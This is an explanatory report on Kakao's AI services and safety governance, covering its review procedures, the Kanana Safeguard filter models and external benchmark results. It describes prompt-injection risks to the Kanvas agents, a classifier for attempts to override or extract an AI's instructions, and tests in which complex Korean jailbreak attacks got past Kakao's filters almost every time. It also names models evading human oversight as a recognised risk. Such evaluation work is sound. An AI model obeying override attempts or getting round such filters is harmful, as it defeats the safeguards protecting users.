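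A month before the launch, OpenAI promised in *ChatGPT and Kakao* to document how data flows and what controls users have. Its help page for the service has one short paragraph on the subject. The PIPC does not appear to have ruled on ChatGPT for Kakao. In March 2026 it criticised the privacy policies of generative AI services in general, and OpenAI and Kakao were among eleven companies at a meeting on how to improve them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*.

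### Matching the model to the request

Outside the ChatGPT service, Kakao wants software to choose a model based on how difficult each request is. A simple text edit, for example, doesn't need the largest model, said Roh Byung-seok, Kakao's head of foundation models (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*).

In Kakao's design, a small Kanana Nano model on the user's phone handles about half of all requests. The rest go to servers, where an "AI Conductor" selects a model for each one based on its complexity. Kakao hopes to cut the cost of running AI on its servers by up to 90%, according to Money Today's *50 million Kakaotalk users and "One Person, One AI"*.

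A rough calculation shows how much of this has to come from the choice of model. Suppose that N requests would each cost c on a large server model, and that phones take half of them. For the total to fall by 90%, the average cost c′ of the other half has to satisfy

(N/2) · c′ = 0.1 · N · c, so c′ = 0.2c

The remaining requests would have to cost a fifth as much as before. In practice they would have to cost even less, because the phones handle the easy requests, which were already cheaper. The 90% is a target, and Kakao has to reach it without sending hard requests to models too weak to handle them.

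Kakao has tested the phone part with Kanana in KakaoTalk, an assistant inside the messenger that is separate from the discontinued app. Kakao worried that having to download a model first would put users off, but in the closed test over 80% of those invited completed the download. About 70% kept using the service, mostly for reminders and schedule briefings. These rates are high, but people who accept an invitation to test an AI assistant are likely to be keener than the average KakaoTalk user. In February 2026, Kakao planned to open the service to everyone on Android and iOS by the end of March.

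Kakao announced a partnership with Google in the same month. It is working with the Android team on AI that runs on phones, and on services for Google's AI glasses. It was also discussing using Google's TPUs, chips designed for AI, to rely less on graphics processors. In May Kakao adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark for AI-generated content.

The savings matter because Kakao wants its AI business to break even in 2028, as 유 (2026) reported in *카카오, 1500억 자사주 매입·소각 추진···AI 매출 키워 2028년 흑자 목표(종합)*. If each request is expensive, more users mean larger losses. Kakao expects cheap AI to attract more people and improve its recommendations, which would bring in advertising and shopping revenue.

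### AI for All

Kakao is also building a service without OpenAI's models as part of "AI for All", a Ministry of Science and ICT project to offer the whole population AI built on Korean models. In August 2026 the ministry chose groups led by Kakao and the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT from six applicants, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. It is lending them 512 Nvidia B200 processors this year, with 256 for the top-ranked group and 128 for each of the others. The ministry kept the ranking secret, so it's unclear how many Kakao got. The state is due to help pay for running the services from 2027.

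Kakao's group has 14 members, including several LG companies, Shinhan Bank and Seoul National University Hospital. It plans to use two Kanana models and two of LG's EXAONE models, with the telecoms company LG Uplus running the models and processors. People will reach the service through KakaoTalk or by phone, without installing a new app.

Kakao wants the service to finish tasks as well as answer questions. For example, if an elderly person is entitled to a benefit, the service should explain it and then submit the application. But Kim Se-woong, the Kakao vice president in charge, said it would at first be a basic chatbot with some agent functions, according to 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스*.

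The target is 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Kim based the first figure on the early growth of services such as KakaoPay, but admitted that it also reflected what the company felt it had to achieve. The government planned a closed check of all three trial services for 16 October, according to *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는* (김, 2026). In early November Kakao still intended to launch by the end of the year, which would leave very little time to reach 5 million.

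### Does Kakao depend too much on others?

Kakao's most widely publicised AI service runs on models from OpenAI, which competes with Kakao for the same users. OpenAI decides which models to supply, and people who sign up through KakaoTalk can move to the ChatGPT app with the same account. Kakao's phone assistant has to work within operating systems that Google and Apple control.

Chung responds that rivals also depend on other companies. New AI agents usually begin by asking for access to a person's email, calendar and messages, which belong to outside platforms. KakaoTalk already has years of information about its users' daily lives, interests and relationships, which on this view matters more than having the largest model. Chung told investors that competitors could not build such a network quickly, as 정 reported.

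This is a reasonable argument about competition, but Kakao still depends on OpenAI. Kakao also needs its users' permission to use what they have written, and half of the context in a chat belongs to someone else. AI for All could be a better answer if it shows that Kanana and EXAONE can support a popular service on their own.

### Kanana Space and Kanvas

Kakao's next attempt to use this context is Kanana Space, an assistant it presented on 13 October 2026. Users will open it anywhere in KakaoTalk by swiping with two fingers, then speak or type. It can find information in past conversations, sort unread messages, manage a schedule and change settings. In a demonstration, it picked out work-related messages, summarised them and drafted a reply. Kakao plans to add shopping, bookings and money transfers, and later connect it to services outside Kakao.

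An assistant that can send messages and money can send them by mistake. Kim Dae-nyeon, Kakao's head of design, said users would have to check and approve important actions such as messages and payments. This should prevent many errors if people read what they are approving, but it does less to prevent earlier errors, such as a summary that leaves out an urgent message.

Kanvas, which Kakao presented at the same event, lets people set up teams of AI agents on their own computers, including for tasks that repeat on a schedule. Each agent gets a separate browser. Browsers keep people logged in to websites, so an agent sharing one with others could get into accounts it doesn't need. With separate browsers, an agent that makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions on a web page should only be able to misuse the accounts its user has opened to it. Lee's report mentions no approval step for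 Kanvas like the one in Kanana Space, although scheduled tasks may well run when nobody is watching.

Kakao staff began testing Kanvas in late October, and the company wants to release it by the end of 2026. In the first half of 2027, it plans to add a space to KakaoTalk where people can use agents from Kakao, its partners and other users. Kanana Space was due to start a closed test in December with people who had signed up in advance. As of 5 December, there were no reports that the test had begun.

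## Ethics principles, the AI Safety Initiative and safety filters

Kakao's ethics rules are older than its language models. In January 2018 it published an Algorithm Ethics Charter, which it describes as the first from a South Korean company. It later added clauses on inclusion, protecting children and privacy, according to its yearly technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024). In March 2023 it introduced nine principles for responsible AI across the group, and in late 2024 it added a tenth.

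The ten principles cover social ethics, inclusion, human rights, discrimination, transparency, security, privacy, user protection, unintended effects and user autonomy. In the last, which is the new one, Kakao promises to try to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that it weakens their autonomy or endangers them. Kakao said it added this principle because heavy reliance on imperfect AI had put lives at risk in some cases.

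Most of the principles promise effort, so it would be hard to show that Kakao had broken one. The transparency principle also has an exception. Under Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, the company will explain its use of AI only "to the extent that it does not impair corporate competitiveness".

### The checklist

To put the principles into practice, Kakao produced a self-assessment tool with 63 questions in November 2023. It then turned this into a core checklist for the whole group, built around seven matters it considered essential, including bias and transparency. The checklist follows an AI service through four stages:

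1. planning and design
2. collecting and processing data
3. developing the model or service
4. operation and monitoring

Before a launch or an update, the technology or AI lead of the company concerned fills in the checklist. Lawyers review it, the chief executive signs it, and the company sends it to the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee.

This body started in July 2022 as a committee where eight Kakao companies shared information. In April 2024 Kakao reorganised it as a "control tower" that sets common rules, and it grew to ten companies. But in Kakao's description of the procedure, the subcommittee only receives and keeps the completed checklists. The chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the launch, makes the decision.

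Lee Sang-ho chaired the subcommittee and at the time also led Kanana X, the AI services unit. Lee was still chair in December 2025.

### How Kakao ASI works

Kakao announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) at its developer conference in October 2024. The initiative consists of the ethical principles, a risk management cycle and a decision-making structure.

In the cycle, Kakao identifies, assesses and responds to risks, repeating these steps from a system's design through to its updates. It divides the risks into technical ones, which AI causes, and ethical ones, which people cause. The ethical risks include harm from negligence or mistakes as well as deliberate misuse, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. Kakao separates the two types because, in its view, different risks need different tests. But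 many harms have both causes, such as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime and gets it.

Three levels of the company take part in the decision:

| Level | Who it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | A team set up in April 2024 under Kim Kyung-hoon | Runs the cycle, shares the results and updates the rules |
| ERM Committee | The committee for risks across the whole company, which meets monthly | Reviews and agrees the assessment, and decides what management has to settle |
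| Management | Kakao's executives | Gives final approval for release |

Management can therefore stop a release. The ERM Committee could perhaps hold one up by refusing to agree, though Kakao doesn't describe what would happen then. AI Safety gives an opinion but has no stated veto. At the end of 2024 it was part of Kanana X, so the reviewers and developers had the same boss.

Suppose a Kakao team builds a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. The team asks for a review, and AI Safety examines the plan with staff from the legal, privacy, security, public relations and external affairs departments. They might find that the chatbot could invent a dose, which is a risk from AI, or that users could ask how to get prescription drugs illegally, which is a risk from people. AI Safety tests the chatbot and returns its findings. The team makes changes, such as adding a filter, and AI Safety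 gives a final opinion. The ERM Committee then reviews the assessment, and management decides.

Kakao has published the order of these steps but not the standards. It doesn't say how many invented doses would be too many, or what happens if AI Safety objects and management wants to go ahead. It also doesn't say who would take the chatbot offline if it gave dangerous advice after launch, or how quickly. Kakao's subsidiary KakaoBank is more specific. It rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk, and its chief AI governance officer must approve any high-risk model.

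Kakao's published descriptions also contain no capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards), no conditions for halting development, and no requirement that anyone outside the company review a model.

Naver's framework of June 2024 goes further in some respects. It names two dangers, misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer influence an AI system. Naver aims to assess its most capable systems every three months, and sooner if their performance increases sixfold (Naver, 2024). These triggers are for testing and don't oblige Naver to stop anything, but they are specific enough for an outsider to ask whether Naver has kept to them, which is much harder to do with Kakao ASI.

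### The Seoul pledges and the AI Basic Act

The difference may come partly from what the two companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Kakao joined 13 others, including Naver, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a general promise to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits. Naver also signed the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose 16 original signatories did not include Kakao. Signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

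Since 22 January 2026, Kakao has also had legal duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act. A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that a service uses it, and must label its output. The watermark Kakao adopted in May could help with the labelling. High-impact uses of AI, such as assessing loan applications, carry further duties, but these matter more to KakaoBank than to an ordinary chat assistant. The largest fine is 30 million won, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

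The Act's duties on advanced AI cover only systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Their developers have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Kanana Flag, at about 5.2×10²³ operations, reached roughly half a percent of that threshold. There is no public figure for the 155B model. Even if all its parameters worked on every token, it would need this many tokens to reach the threshold:

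10²⁶ / (6 × 155×10⁹) ≈ 1.08×10¹⁴

That is 108 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as Flag was trained on. So Kakao ASI is almost certainly voluntary for Kakao's own models, though it closely resembles what the law requires of the biggest developers.

### Evidence that Kakao follows its rules

Kakao has published a technology ethics report every year since 2023. The 2024 edition lists 40 activities across the group, but these include a simplified KakaoTalk manual and conference attendance as well as Kakao ASI, so the total is a poor measure of safety. Figures for how many services went through the checklist, and how many Kakao changed, delayed or cancelled as a result, would be more useful, but the report gives none for the whole group.

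It includes one measured result, from an older AI filter for comments on news articles. The number of abusive comments that users reported and Kakao deleted was 94.7% lower in 2023 than in late 2020, when the filter was new. This is encouraging, although the number would also fall if people wrote fewer comments.

In 2025 the subcommittee added a checklist for protecting children and teenagers, drawing on UNICEF's work, and Kakao made an ethics training video for staff, according to Digital Today's *Kakao publishes 2025 technology ethics report practicing technology for people* (2025). Kakao also added human rights criteria to its core checklist that year. All of this is good evidence that the procedures exist and that Kakao keeps working on them, but weak evidence that they have ever stopped anything.

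### Kanana Safeguard

In 2024, Kakao began developing a guardrail model for its own services. A guardrail model is a separate model that checks what users ask or what an AI answers, and flags harmful content. In May 2025, Kakao released three such models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and called this a first for a Korean company (Kakao (2025)).

| Model | Size | What it reads | What it flags |
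|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | 8B | The user's message, with or without the AI's answer | Hate, harassment, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Safeguard-Siren | 8B | The user's message | Questions unsuitable for minors, and requests involving professional advice, personal information or intellectual property |
| Safeguard-Prompt | 2.1B | The user's message | Attempts to override an AI's instructions or make it reveal them |

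The main model assesses the whole exchange. If a user asks how to steal a friend's belongings, it flags the message as crime, but if the AI then refuses, it judges the exchange safe. Siren can flag a message before the AI answers. In an example from Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, someone with an injured hand asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, can be used as a disinfectant. Siren flags this as a request for professional advice because a wrong answer could hurt the person.

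Each model outputs a single token that stands for either "safe" or one category of unsafe content. This keeps the time and computation needed for a verdict close to the minimum, but the model gives no explanation and names only one category, even if a message falls into several.

Kakao's developers had very few Korean examples of attacks to train Safeguard-Prompt on. They machine-translated foreign ones, then retranslated or deleted those whose meaning had changed. Specialists and a language model wrote more. The developers tuned the finished model to avoid false alarms, even though it would miss more attacks. They thought blocking an ordinary request was the worse mistake, since the main model could still catch a harmful answer.

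On Kakao's own Korean test, the main model scored 0.946 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. Despite this high score, most of its alarms could be wrong in everyday use if harmful messages are rare. Suppose that half of the test items were harmful and that both kinds of error were equally common. The model would then have caught 94.6% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if only 100 out of 10,000 real messages were harmful, it would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 535 others, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right.

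Kakao also states that "safe" means only that the model detected nothing in its categories, so a message can be dangerous in some other way and still pass. It adds that no filter can prevent every attack.

### What outsiders measured

Kakao wrote both the test and the filter, which gave its model an advantage over rivals trained on different definitions of harm. *SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the IT services company Samsung SDS, compared Kanana Safeguard with Samsung's own filter. On Samsung's private Korean test, Kanana Safeguard scored 0.896, almost level with Samsung's filter at 0.900 and ahead of Meta's Llama Guard 4 at 0.827. On five public English tests it averaged 0.76, against 0.83 for Samsung's filter, 0.79 for Alibaba's and 0.62 for Meta's.

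Samsung was testing a competitor's filter, partly with its own data, so one might expect the results to favour Samsung. The near tie in Korean is therefore fairly strong support for Kakao's claim to do well in that language. *K-SafeGuard* (2026), by Marker-Inc-Korea, which also makes a competing filter, gives Kanana Safeguard lower scores, between 0.745 and 0.804 on four tests.

Safeguard-Prompt did much worse. Its F1 averaged 0.63 in Samsung's Korean tests, against 0.86 for Samsung's equivalent. It missed 40% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless items mixed in with them, but only 5% of a separate set of ordinary questions. Amazon's filter scored about the same as Kakao's, and Microsoft's scored lower.

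Lee and colleagues also ran all three Kakao models together against Korean attacks of increasing complexity. The attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time in the simplest group and 99.7% of the time in the most complex. Samsung's pair of filters let through 0.5% of the most complex attacks. Samsung generated these attacks itself, and its developers may have had similar ones in mind when they trained their filters. But a biased test alone can't explain a failure rate of almost 100%. Kakao's plan to rely on the main model when Safeguard-Prompt misses something did not work in this test.

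The Safeguard models check text, so they may miss harmful actions by AI agents, such as sending money to the wrong person. In October 2026, Kim Kyung-hoon said Kakao was building a system to detect, assess and respond to risks from agents and would soon apply it to services, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*.

### The AssurAI results

A filter works outside a language model, so Kakao also tests how safely its models themselves answer. On 18 August 2026 it published results for its two small instruction-tuned models on AssurAI, a Korean safety test with 9,560 text items in 35 risk categories. Higher scores are better.

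| Size class | Kanana-2 | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kakao ran the test on its own platform, and another AI model graded the answers, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

Kakao also helped to make the test. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) designed it with several partners. Experts wrote the first 10% of the items and paid online workers wrote the rest. Three people labelled each item independently. Kakao, with three employees among the authors, tried the items on commercial models and reported back so that the team could improve them.

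These ties weaken the result because Kakao knew the items well before it trained the models and chose which rivals to compare. An AI judge can also give higher scores to a certain style of answer, such as a flat refusal, and the overall score doesn't show whether Kanana refuses harmless requests too often.

On the other hand, the same judge graded every model, and the dataset is public, so Google, Alibaba or anyone else can repeat the comparison. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If the items are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average is at most

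0.5 / √9,560 ≈ 0.005

Even the smallest gap, 0.02, is several times that. A biased judge could still account for a gap of 0.02, but would less easily account for the 0.12 lead over the smaller Qwen model. The results are reasonable evidence that Kanana is at least as safe in Korean as similar small models, though they don't show that a score of 0.70 is safe enough.

Kakao released both models on 28 July, three weeks before it published the scores. It now plans to routinely run safety tests before releasing any model, and to extend them to agents.

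### Tests by the state

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, and Kakao joined its consortium of companies, universities and research bodies. In December 2025 the science ministry published the country's first state safety evaluation of an AI model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

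This is better evidence than Kakao's own tests because Kakao did not publish its own scores. The comparison was easy, though, because both rival models dated from 2024 and Llama 3.1 had come last of the four models that Lim and colleagues tested with AssurAI.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that need national attention, including models that help make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. AssurAI has a category for weapons but none for evading oversight.

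By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models, all after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). It has published its results for Kanana, and the science ministry said that state bodies in other countries rarely do this for commercial models. South Korea has no legal channel for the state to receive and inspect a model before launch. Unless Kakao arranges an outside test, only Kakao will check its next model before release.
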